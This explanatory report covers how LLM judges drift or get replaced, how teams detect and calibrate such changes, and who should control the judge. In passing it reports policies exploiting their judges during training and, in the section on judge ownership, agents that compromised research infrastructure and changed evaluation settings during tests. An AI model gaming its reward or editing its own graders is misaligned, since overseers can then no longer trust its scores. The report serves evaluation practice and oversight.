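The result for the new model is weak evidence that the system can tell the two causes apart. The new model was more lenient, and the live alarm responds only to falling scores, so the system was unlikely to attribute the change to the product. Two of the 60 successes were also probably early false alarms, because a separate comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%.

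The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers live scores, as a real product fault would. In half of these runs the product also became worse, and "judge" still counted as the right verdict. In all ten errors, the system attributed the change to the product. With a guard window of 50 items, it made 29 such errors. The method did better on summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more and the anchor alarm came sooner.

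With too few anchors, the system can wrongly attribute a change in the judge to the product. Li tested this by artificially lowering the judge's scores by 0.25. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, the system attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot replies and 58 of 60 on summaries. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every 5 items, it did so in none of the 60 runs on chatbot replies and 5 of the 60 on summaries. A stricter judge sets off the live alarm sooner when the strong judge samples live items more often, so a team that samples more also needs to rescore anchors more often.

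With a short guard window, the whole system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. The 300-item window that produced the 110 correct verdicts raised that to 68–71%. Rescoring anchors made up about 20 percentage points of the cost. At the prices Li used, the 200 anchor scores needed per 1,000 live items cost 31 cents, plus the one-off cost of human labels. Another set-up cost 21% as much as the strong judge but missed most faults in the product.

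Monitoring is probably harder in live use than in these simulations. Li used stored scores, so each version of the judge always gave the same item the same score, whereas many real judges' scores for the same item vary between runs.

### A simpler check with 20 to 100 outputs

A team that doesn't need a continuous alarm can rescore its anchors all at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this with 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. Twelve models graded the essays, and Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models. The newer model's average differed from the older one's by 19 to 133 points, with three of the newer models stricter and two more lenient.

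A paired test, which compares the two models' scores for the same essay, detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time with 20 essays. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. In general, halving the size of the shift roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed, so a team should first decide the smallest shift that would matter.

Like the z-test, the paired test is more likely to produce a false alarm the more often a team repeats it. If the checks were independent, a team that ran it every month with a 5% false-alarm rate would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The test is better suited to a single check after a known event, such as a provider's announcement.

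A live alarm could be another such event, prompting the shop to rescore all 200 anchors immediately, for about 31 cents, instead of waiting for a guard window to pass. Neither Li nor Sunkavalli tested this combination. The combination would also miss a judge that had become more lenient, because that change sets off no live alarm and can hide a real decline in the chatbot.

Tracking only the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores is not enough, because correlation stays the same when all the judge's scores shift equally. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

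### What an average gap can miss

The average gap, by contrast, detects an origin change but can miss an order change. If a new judge marks short replies half a point lower and long ones half a point higher, the average may not move. Opposite shifts partly cancelled out in this way in the Gemma upgrade that Zhang and Yang tested.

The shop could catch such a change by betting separately on weak, middling and strong anchors, but this would take longer. It would have 30 bets instead of ten, so the threshold would rise from 200 to 600, and each group would get only a third of the rescoring. In the example with 10% growth per anchor, detecting a shift in one group would take 68 anchors from that group, or about 204 anchors in all. The shop would need 2,040 live replies instead of 560. For the same reason, Li didn't divide the anchors by topic, and accepted that a change affecting only one topic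 would be harder to detect.

### Choosing and maintaining anchors

Anchors should resemble the live outputs, because a judge may change more on one kind of material than on another. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma's average shift was much larger on the anchor set, which included proposals chosen for their known flaws, than on the other proposals. The judge should also grade the anchors with the rubric it uses for live outputs. When Sunkavalli asked judges for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some became much stricter and others more lenient on the same essays.

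Research on another kind of anchor suggests that middling examples are especially useful. In tests that compare answers in pairs, "anchor" often means a reference model that the judge compares with every other model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the reference on 750 prompts and checked how well each resulting ranking matched the one from comparing every pair of models.

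With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation with human rankings was 0.96 when the reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, but 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest. On about 500 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those comparisons didn't show how the others ranked. Across five judges, the choice of reference affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge did. The best reference also changes as models improve. If the shop compares each new chatbot with the same old one, the new chatbots will eventually win nearly every time, and their scores will no longer show which is best.

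The same reasoning probably applies to labelled anchor sets. A more lenient judge can't raise a score of 5 out of 5 and a stricter one can't lower a 1, so replies with those scores can't reveal such changes. The shop should therefore include plenty of middling replies, along with enough weak and strong ones to show whether the judge now treats them differently.

Anchors become less useful if the judge has learned from them. If the shop trains a reward model on its anchors, or adjusts a judge's prompt until the judge matches their labels, the judge may agree with staff on those replies but not on live ones. Public material carries a similar risk. In Zhang and Yang's study, the gap between judge versions was 0.155 standard deviations larger for proposals that a judge recognised. Recognised proposals also tended to be older and more highly rated, which may explain part of the difference. The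 shop should keep its anchors private and use other labelled replies to train judges and write their prompts.

Human labels also go out of date. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and adds the new rule to the judge's prompt. The judge will now rightly mark down saved replies that promise 30 days, and the anchor alarm will go off. The judge has changed, but the old labels make the change look like a mistake. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically by the current standard. The shop would then need to calculate a new baseline.

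### How educational testing checks its scorers

Testing organisations faced this problem long before AI judges existed. If students' average essay score falls between two years, the students may have written worse essays or the scorers may have become stricter. The usual check is trend scoring, in which current scorers rescore a sample of essays from the earlier year (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022, *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*).

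The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) uses trend scoring to compare scorers across years. To check consistency within a year, it has a second scorer mark 5% of answers in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones. For an AI judge, rescoring an anchor set serves the purpose of trend scoring, and measuring test–retest agreement serves that of the within-year check.

The choice of old papers to rescore can create the appearance of drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which scorers give half of the papers a 1 and half a 2, regardless of the earlier score. The table shows the results for three selections of 100 old papers.

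| Earlier scores of the chosen papers | Earlier average | New average | Scorers appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones and 50 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | Unchanged |
| 10 ones and 90 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter |
| 80 ones and 20 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

The scorers behave the same way in every row, but the averages move because some papers with high scores were lucky the first time and some with low scores were unlucky. Real scorers are more consistent, so the effect is smaller, but it can still cause false alarms. In simulations, the standard test kept to its intended false-alarm rate only when the chosen papers had the same mix of scores as the earlier year.

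The solution is to use a second score from the earlier year as the baseline. Donoghue and Sgammato group papers by their first score, then compare each group's new scores with the second scores that papers with the same first score received in the earlier year. With this baseline, false alarms averaged about 2% or less, however they chose the papers. They note that the same problem arises when one automated scoring system replaces another. If the shop uses the judge's March scores to pick 40 replies at each score from 1 to 5, it should run the judge on them again in March and use the second run as its baseline.

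Human scorers may drift less than AI judges. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that the cumulative effect of drift was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered Sunkavalli's average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the human figure is for students' overall test results rather than scores for one essay. But a provider can replace a judge overnight, so an AI team needs to check more often than once a year.

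Testing organisations also correct for drift. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes adjusting the later scores by the average difference between the two groups of scorers. Sunkavalli made a similar correction for AI judges, adjusting each version using 100 essays with human scores. On average, this removed the false 133-point decline, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. It did not correct disagreements about individual essays. When scorers have drifted too far, testing organisations may treat the question as a new one or drop it from the comparison. The shop could similarly start a new line on its chart.

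## How should a judge be replaced, and when should the old one be restored?

A team can limit the damage from a bad replacement judge by testing it on saved outputs before its scores count, and by keeping the old judge available. Returning to the old judge is simple at a release gate but much harder once a model has learned from the new judge's scores, and it may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old judge.

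### A test before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 judge calls. Both judges score the same anchors. These must resemble the material the judges will grade and include some outputs known to be sound and some known to be flawed. The team then makes three checks in this order.

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution loss | The new judge gives over half the anchors the same score, or separates sound from flawed ones by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
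| Order change | The two judges' rankings agree less than two runs of either judge do | Rescore with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Origin change | The judges disagree about pass or fail on more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate: convert old scores to the new scale |

Resolution comes first because no conversion can repair its loss.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention and formalised them only after most of their data existed. The test's success on the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral upgrades is therefore weak evidence that it works. Any limit on pass/fail disagreement from 2% to 12% would have led to the same actions, but three upgrades are too few to show that these limits suit other judges.

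The share of identical scores was a more dependable sign of resolution loss than the gap between sound and flawed anchors. The new Mistral judge separated the two kinds of anchor by only 0.24 standard deviations, but when the researchers resampled the anchors, the gap fell below 0.30 only about half the time. The share of identical scores was about 90% on the anchors, which clearly showed the loss.

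For Qwen and Gemma, 16 to 24 anchors were enough to reproduce the full set's verdict at least 94% of the time. The mix of anchor types matters more than the number of anchors. When the researchers drew eight anchors without regard to type, 62% of the draws could not be used to compare sound outputs with flawed ones.

### GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

The first test of the thresholds on judges not used to set them was an upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Each version scored the 48 anchors three times. The researchers then had both versions score 220 other research proposals to check whether the result from the anchors was right.

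| | 48 anchors | 220 other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| How much stricter GPT-5.5 was | 0.45 standard deviations | 0.73 standard deviations |
| Pass/fail disagreement | 12.5% | 32.7% |
| Pass/fail disagreement after calibration | | 19.1% |

GPT-5.5 still separated sound anchors from flawed ones by 3.11 standard deviations, so it had not lost resolution. The pass/fail disagreement was 12.5%, above the 10% limit, so the researchers' rule called for calibration. The larger sample confirmed that GPT-5.5 was stricter, but showed that the anchors had understated the change. Because 12.5% was close to the limit, smaller sets of anchors gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger check whenever a result falls near a threshold.

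The calibration rule was fitted to the anchors and converts GPT-5.4's scores to GPT-5.5's scale without changing their order. It reduced the number of proposals on which the versions disagreed from 72 to 42. Some of the remaining disagreement is presumably random variation, and the rest reflects differences that no such rule can remove.

The researchers made this comparison only after their planned one showed no benefit from calibration. The planned test measured whether calibration helped to pick the same top 30% of proposals as GPT-5.5. It could not have shown one, because a rule that preserves the order of the scores can't change which proposals are at the top. Calibration is therefore useful for a pass mark but not for choosing the best outputs from a list that one judge has scored.

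In a second trial, switching from a cheaper DeepSeek model to a stronger one made scores 0.42 standard deviations more lenient, and the rule again called for calibration. Zhang and Yang did not score the other proposals with these models, so nobody knows whether calibration would have helped.

### The check for order changes

Both trials left out the second check. Zhang and Yang report the figures needed to do it for four upgrades. In all four, the old and new judges agreed with each other less than either judge agreed with itself across two runs.

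| Rank correlation on the anchors | Old judge with new | Two runs of the less consistent judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Under the full test, the GPT upgrade therefore required either rescoring or keeping GPT-5.4. A check that every upgrade fails can't help a team choose between upgrades. But skipping it is also risky, because Gemma qualified for calibration under the shortened test even though its ranking had changed. Conversion rules fitted on the anchors predicted Gemma 4's scores with an average error of 1.2 to 1.4 points, which was worse than the 1.0 from reusing Gemma 3's scores.

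The size of the difference is probably a better guide than whether there is one. A team that reports only averages could accept a difference of 0.04. A team that uses the judge to pick winners has more reason to rescore, even when the difference is that small. GPT-5.5's top 30% differed from GPT-5.4's by 18 proposals out of 66, compared with 12 between two runs of GPT-5.5.

### What calibration and partial rescoring buy

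Calibrating a judge against human scores has similar limits. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 for the Brazilian practice essays. Of all the essays, 56% had passing human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, a strict judge. Correcting Nova Lite's scores by their average gap from human scores on 100 essays cut these false failures to 10%, but raised false passes from 1% to 16%. If the human scores were right, the judge still made the wrong decision on about a quarter of the essays.

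Labelling more essays would not have helped much. Across the 12 judges, the typical error was 191 points without calibration, 167 after calibration on ten essays and 160 after calibration on 100.

Rescoring everything with the new judge avoids conversion but can be expensive. Zhang and Yang simulated a team that could afford to rescore only some proposals and had to pick the top 30% from a mixture of old and new scores. Calibration does help here, because without it the list combines two scales. If the new judge is more lenient, the rescored proposals have an unfair advantage.

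For the Qwen upgrade, the team's picks overlapped by 78% with those it would have made after rescoring everything. Calibrating the old scores on the anchors raised the overlap to 83%. When the team rescored 80 to 150 proposals and estimated the remaining scores with a statistical model, the overlap rose to 90–94%.

However, matching the new judge more closely did not lead to better choices, as measured by human reviewers' ratings of every proposal's soundness. The picks from simple calibration fell 0.32 points short of the best possible average rating, and those from the statistical model fell 0.46 short. With Gemma, the picks based on uncorrected scores were already close to the best possible, so rescoring would have gained little by this measure.

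### What to record about each judge version

A team can reproduce a score only if it has recorded everything that produced it.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The dated snapshot, or a hash of the weights (a short code that changes if the file does) | A general model name can start to point to a different model |
| The full text sent to the judge, including the rubric and the order of answers | The template alone doesn't show what the judge saw |
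| Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and random seed | Each can change the verdict or cut it off |
| The parser's code and the number of replies it could not read | A parser can turn an unreadable reply into a score |
| Thresholds, conversion rules and the weights of combined signals | The same score can lead to a different decision |
| Every raw reply, with its date and judge version | The team can correct a parsing error without running the judge again |

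Some of this information is easy to lose. Google Cloud offers model names that always point to the latest stable Gemini model, so a log that records only such a name doesn't identify the exact model used as the judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for both its evaluation platform and its service for storing prompts. A team whose only copy of a rubric is stored there would need to move it by then.

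Monitoring software can also change the judge version by default. *Manage LLM-as-a-Judge evaluators via the API* (Marlies, 2026) describes an early programming interface for Langfuse, a tool for monitoring AI applications. Langfuse numbered each judge version, but when a team saved a new version under an existing name, all active monitoring rules switched to it. A chart could then combine scores from the old and new versions unless the team stored the version number with each score.

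Even a complete record doesn't make every score reproducible. Zhang and Yang published the raw replies from 14,882 judge calls, with hashes of their prompts and code. Anyone can repeat the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral calls with the same weights and random seeds. But OpenAI's service rejected the temperature setting for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so they had to use the defaults. For a hosted judge like this, the saved replies may be the only reliable evidence of how it behaved.

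### Running both judges side by side

The safest way to replace a judge is to let the old one keep making decisions while the new one scores the same outputs. A team should compare several candidates on its own material, because the best judge depends on the task. When Yang and colleagues tested judges on LLMBar, PandaLM and Chatbot Arena, a different model was the most accurate on each.

SpeechMap, a public project that tests whether AI models will write contentious speech, carefully replaced its judge in March 2026. The old judge, a GPT-4o snapshot, had sorted responses into categories such as complete, evasive and denial. To find a cheaper one, the project gave several models 500 responses that GPT-4o had already graded. It included 100 answers to the requests that models most often refused, to check that the provider's safety filter would not block the judge.

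Most candidate judges agreed with GPT-4o on slightly less than 80% of responses. In many of the disputed cases, the candidates agreed with one another, so SpeechMap reviewed 60 of these and corrected some of GPT-4o's verdicts. This review would not have caught errors that the candidates shared with GPT-4o.

The project chose xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which cut the average cost of judging a model's responses from $9.91 to $0.66. It then rejudged all 569,000 saved responses from 269 models, which would cost about $180 at the new price. About 5% of verdicts changed. The overall share of complete responses fell only from 63.8% to 63.6%, because the 11,095 responses that changed from complete to evasive were mostly offset by 9,637 that changed the other way.

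The total stayed steady, but the results for individual models changed much more. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini rose from 54% to 64% complete, and Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 83% to 75%. The new judge came from xAI, which SpeechMap also ranks, but xAI's average moved by no more than a point. SpeechMap kept the old verdicts, so anyone can compare the two judges.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, replaced the judges for three tests in its Intelligence Index. It gave the index a new version number and updated every published score. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. The firm also updated another test in the same release, so the new judges may not explain all of the change. Making the two changes separately would have shown the effect of each.

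If the online shop changes judges after June and has saved replies from its earlier chatbots, it could restate its results in the same way.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| March chatbot | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| June chatbot | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| September chatbot | not scored | 3.7 |

The new judge's scores for both chatbots show a gain of 0.3 points, but if the shop compares September's 3.7 with the 3.8 it reported in June, the chatbot will seem to have become worse. The shop should therefore publish the new column as a separate series and keep the old one available. It also needs to lower its pass mark from 3.5 to 3.1, because otherwise the June chatbot, which passed, would now fail.

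This comparison needs only the old judge's saved scores. But measuring the old judge's random variation requires repeated runs, so the team should run it on its anchors at least twice before it becomes unavailable.

### What reversion can and can't undo

Reversion means going back to an earlier judge, or to a model trained before the judge changed. The steps required depend on how the team used the new judge's scores.

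| Use of the new judge | What the team must do as well as restore the old judge |
|---|---|
| Approving releases | Rescore saved outputs and review the decisions made since the change |
| Rewarding a policy | Return to a checkpoint from before the change |
| Labelling preference data | Find the labels, replace them, and retrain the models that learned from them |
| Training a policy whose outputs became training data | Find and remove those outputs, and retrain the models that learned from them |

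A release gate is the easiest case because its verdicts don't alter the models. The shop can rescore every chatbot it tested since the change, withdraw any that should have failed, and reconsider any it wrongly rejected. OpenAI's return to the previous version of GPT-4o was quick partly because the earlier model still existed. It is harder to undo the damage if the judge also chose a checkpoint for further training, because later models are then built on that checkpoint.

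Restoring the old judge doesn't undo what the policy learned from the new one. Suppose a new judge rewarded short replies until the shop's chatbot stopped mentioning order numbers. The old judge would give a higher score to a reply that mentioned one. But if no reply in a group does, group-relative training has no such reply to reinforce, and the chatbot can keep leaving order numbers out. Returning to a checkpoint from before the change avoids this problem, but the team must then repeat the training done since. A team should therefore save a checkpoint whenever it changes a judge that supplies rewards.

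Labels and outputs are the hardest to recall because they can spread to several models. If a team records which judge version produced each label and which checkpoint wrote each generated text, it can search for the affected data. Without those records, it has to look for signs of the problem in the data, as OpenAI did when it searched its training data for mentions of goblins. By then the next model may already be in training, in which case the team must choose between restarting an expensive run and correcting the behaviour afterwards.

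### When the old judge no longer exists

SpeechMap's new judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, lasted about two months. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reports that xAI announced in early May that it would retire the model on May 15. SpeechMap complained that it had just paid to migrate and had received less than two weeks' notice.

The announcement stated that requests to the model would stop working. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* instead says that the old name keeps working but a newer model, Grok 4.3, answers the requests. A team that missed the notice would have received verdicts from a different judge without an error message or any change to its code, although it might have noticed the change from its bill.

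Other providers have given more notice, though often only a few months.

| Model | Notice | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4o (the snapshot SpeechMap had used) | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Early May 2026 | May 15, 2026 |

SpeechMap could return to its original judge only until January 14. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date. Customized versions of a model become unavailable when the base model does, so a team that fine-tuned a hosted model as its judge can lose that work too.

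The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. OpenAI first directed users of GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and now directs them to GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer would have to repeat the test on GPT-6.1 Sol if it followed the new recommendation.

A shutdown can also interrupt work in progress. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before the English ones. A routine check, in which every judge rescored 12 fixed essays, revealed the loss. The study continued with 11 judges and has no English results for Sonnet 4.

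Developers can keep a model's weights after retiring it. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic commits to doing this for its retired models and acknowledges that retirement limits research. Outside teams still can't use the preserved weights unless Anthropic gives them access.

### Are open weights safer?

A team that downloads a judge's weights can keep using the same model even if the developer retires it or changes it without notice. A judge with open weights can still be poor, as was the Mistral judge that gave nearly everything the same score. The team must also preserve the software that runs the model, because changes to that software can affect the scores.

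SpeechMap decided against using open-weight models. It found the companies that host them unreliable in quality, and renting its own hardware for every test would have made it harder to cut costs. Small specialised classifiers did badly on borderline cases. SpeechMap also expected commercial models to remain available for a long time, but Grok 4.1 Fast did not.

A team could use a hosted judge for everyday decisions and an open-weight judge as a fixed reference. If the provider replaces the hosted judge, the reference judge can still score old and new outputs in the same way. This would help most with tracking trends. The reference judge would not reproduce the hosted judge's individual decisions, because judges from different families often rank outputs differently.

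### Freezing or updating a judge during training

Using one judge for a whole training run keeps rewards comparable, but it gives the policy longer to learn the judge's mistakes, as happened in Wang's experiments. Gao and colleagues predict that training a new reward model at several stages might help, but this is untested.

Zhang and Yang tested a milder form of optimization against a fixed judge. A language model revised 40 research proposals over six rounds, using one judge's feedback. Scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations, and they found no sign that the gains were specific to that judge, though they could not rule out effects smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment changed only the proposals, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights over many more steps, which gives the policy far more opportunity to exploit a judge.

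On this evidence, a reasonable default is to freeze the judge during each stage of training and consider updating it only between stages. Updating it mid-stage is justified if the reward keeps rising while human ratings of the latest answers fall, because the frozen judge is then rewarding the wrong behaviour.

Before a switch, the team should have the old and new judges score several of the policy's current answers to each prompt. Most training compares answers to the same prompt, and an ordinary anchor set may not contain several answers per prompt. The team can also train two short branches from the same checkpoint, one with each judge, and have people compare the results without knowing which judge trained which branch.

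The team should decide in advance what would make it restore the old judge. The table gives some possible triggers for the shop.

| What the shop sees after the switch | Response |
|---|---|
| The new judge gives most replies to a prompt the same score | Restore the old judge and look for the cause |
| On recent replies, staff agree with the new judge less often than with the old one | Restore the old judge and return to the saved checkpoint |
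| The reward rises but staff ratings fall | Stop training, and restore the old judge only if it ranks these replies correctly |
| The average reward falls but replies to each prompt keep the same order | Keep the new judge and adjust any fixed penalties or thresholds |

A fall in the average score is not enough reason to restore the old judge. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 about weak proposals but closer to the human reviewers. If the shop's new judge were like that, restoring the old one would be a mistake.

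## Who should own the judge?

A judge needs an owner who decides when to change it and when to restore the old version. The team that trains a model knows the task well, but it also benefits when the model passes. A sensible compromise is for that team to run the judges it uses in training, while other people control the judge used for release decisions.

### Five powers

Owning a judge involves five powers, which a company can give to different people. Suppose the online shop's pass mark is 3.5 and its new chatbot has scored 3.4. The table shows how someone could use each power to turn that fail into a pass.

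| Power | How it could change the result |
|---|---|
| Write the rubric | Remove a criterion on which the chatbot does badly |
| Change the judge | Switch to a more lenient model |
| Set the bar | Lower the pass mark to 3.4 |
| Approve a release | Make an exception for this chatbot |
| Order a reversion | Restore an earlier judge that gave higher scores |

A team that holds all five powers can get a pass without cheating. It may have real reasons to change the judge, such as an ambiguous criterion or a more lenient model that is cheaper. But it is more likely to look for those reasons after a fail than after a pass. Suppose a chatbot just below the bar has a one-in-five chance of passing under each reasonable version of the rubric. A team that tries up to five versions and stops at the first pass will succeed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) if the results are independent. Real versions have much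 in common, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, warned of a similar bias in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They wrote that people who use a financial model are less likely to challenge a result that favours them. MagicSchool's staff investigated when a judge's pass rate collapsed in a day, but a team hoping to release a product would have had less reason to investigate an equally sudden rise.

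OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how agents compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure during evaluations. OpenAI has also reported that agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026. Because of these incidents, a graded system must not be able to edit its grader.

### The training team

The best argument for leaving a judge with the training team is speed. OpenAI is always experimenting with new reward signals, and the work would slow down if another department had to approve each experiment. The training team also knows the task. Shankar and colleagues observed that people work out their criteria by grading outputs, and this team probably reads more outputs than anyone else. It can also trace faults to their source. OpenAI found a likely cause of ChatGPT's goblins by comparing the scores of training outputs, which an outsider might never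 see.

The main risk is that the team will mistake a higher score for a better model. In one of Wang's experiments, the judge came to accept every solution a policy wrote, even as the solutions got worse. A team that used the same judge to approve releases would have shipped that policy.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update had a related weakness, because training and pre-launch tests both relied partly on users' ratings. OpenAI hasn't said who chose these measures, so outsiders can't tell whether separate owners would have chosen differently. But a separate owner could insist on some release tests that don't use the training signals.

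### A separate internal team

An evaluation team inside the company has no model of its own to defend. It can grade every model with the same judge version, anchors and passing threshold, so that scores are comparable between products and over time. It can also keep its test material out of training.

However, making the judge's owner independent does little good if the owner has no authority over launches. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and has since committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch.

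An evaluation team may also know too little about the task. Ding and colleagues found that reading a proposed rubric is a poor way to tell whether it is harmful. The team therefore needs labelled outputs from the product, and often the training team's help to interpret them.

The evaluation team may also have a reason to choose a strict judge and a high bar if managers blame it for bad releases but not for delays to good ones. Strictness causes problems too, as MagicSchool's many false alarms showed. A company can reduce this bias toward strictness by tracking how often the team blocks a good model as well as how often it passes a bad one.

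Finally, moving the judge to another department doesn't remove self-preference if both departments use the company's own models as judges.

### An outside evaluator

An outside evaluator's main advantage is credibility, since customers and regulators have reason to doubt a company that grades itself. Outsiders can also draw attention to risks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites the example of a recent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, which caused concern among AI researchers.

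OpenAI began a trial of outside evaluation in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the actual terms are narrower. According to NPR, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.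 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and considers the four organisations credible, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Limited access could make a faulty judge harder to detect. The early warning about GPT-4o was a vague remark from testers, and an assessor who doesn't hear such remarks may have only the scores. An outside evaluator can also lose its own judge, as SpeechMap did. An evaluator that can only publish its findings holds none of the five powers, although bad publicity may still influence the people who hold them.

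### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out who approves the release of models with dangerous capabilities. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested that models be delayed.

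These arrangements are changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. In September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, but OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

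Control over judges is less clear. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes each stage of testing but not who may add a reward signal, change its weight or edit an automated test. A safety case that relies on a judge's scores should identify the version used and who can change the judge, because a later edit could otherwise undermine the argument unnoticed.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports three recommendations Google published in October for auditing a judge: run it repeatedly on the same output, compare it with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and use several judges. These can be different models grading the same output, or evaluators that each grade one criterion so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

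The correction for chance matters because a lenient judge can look accurate on an easy test set. If 95 of 100 test replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A training team that picks its own test set could unintentionally choose an easy one and overrate its judge. As Lagonsin describes it, Google's advice covers how to check a judge but not who should do it.

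### How banks check their models

Banks have a similar problem with the models they use to approve loans and measure risk, because the people who build a model want the bank to use it. The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the right incentives, the necessary skills and enough influence to get a model changed. Several of its recommendations could apply directly to an AI judge:

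- The people who validate a model should generally not have built it, should not use it, and should have no stake in the result. Developers can do some of the testing if an independent person reviews it critically.
- Validators need explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings to senior managers.
- Only approved people should be able to alter the model's code, and the bank should log every change.
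- When a bank adjusts a model, it should compare the old and new versions with what actually happened.
- The bank should record each time someone overrules the model. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, are often a sign that the model needs revision.

The regulators based this advice on their experience supervising banks, so it describes an established practice that experiments have not shown to work best.

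In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 guidance. The current text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still recommends independent challenge and warns of conflicts between the groups that develop and validate models. But it gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the validators' place in the organisation, and supervisors will not criticise banks merely for not following it.

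It also excludes generative AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. A bank's prompted language-model judge is therefore out of scope, though a conventional classifier may be covered. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for excluded tools.

### What the law requires

Illinois has the strictest audit rule for AI developers in the United States. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and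 pays the auditor, who may hope for repeat business.

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must also publish a framework covering their risk assessments and internal governance. If a developer's risk assessment relies on a judge's scores, an auditor could reasonably ask who can change the judge and whether anyone logs the changes. But the framework deals with catastrophic risks, so an audit would probably not cover judges of tone or flattery like those relevant to GPT-4o.

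Outsiders may learn little from these audits. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted report, although developers must keep each one for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years.

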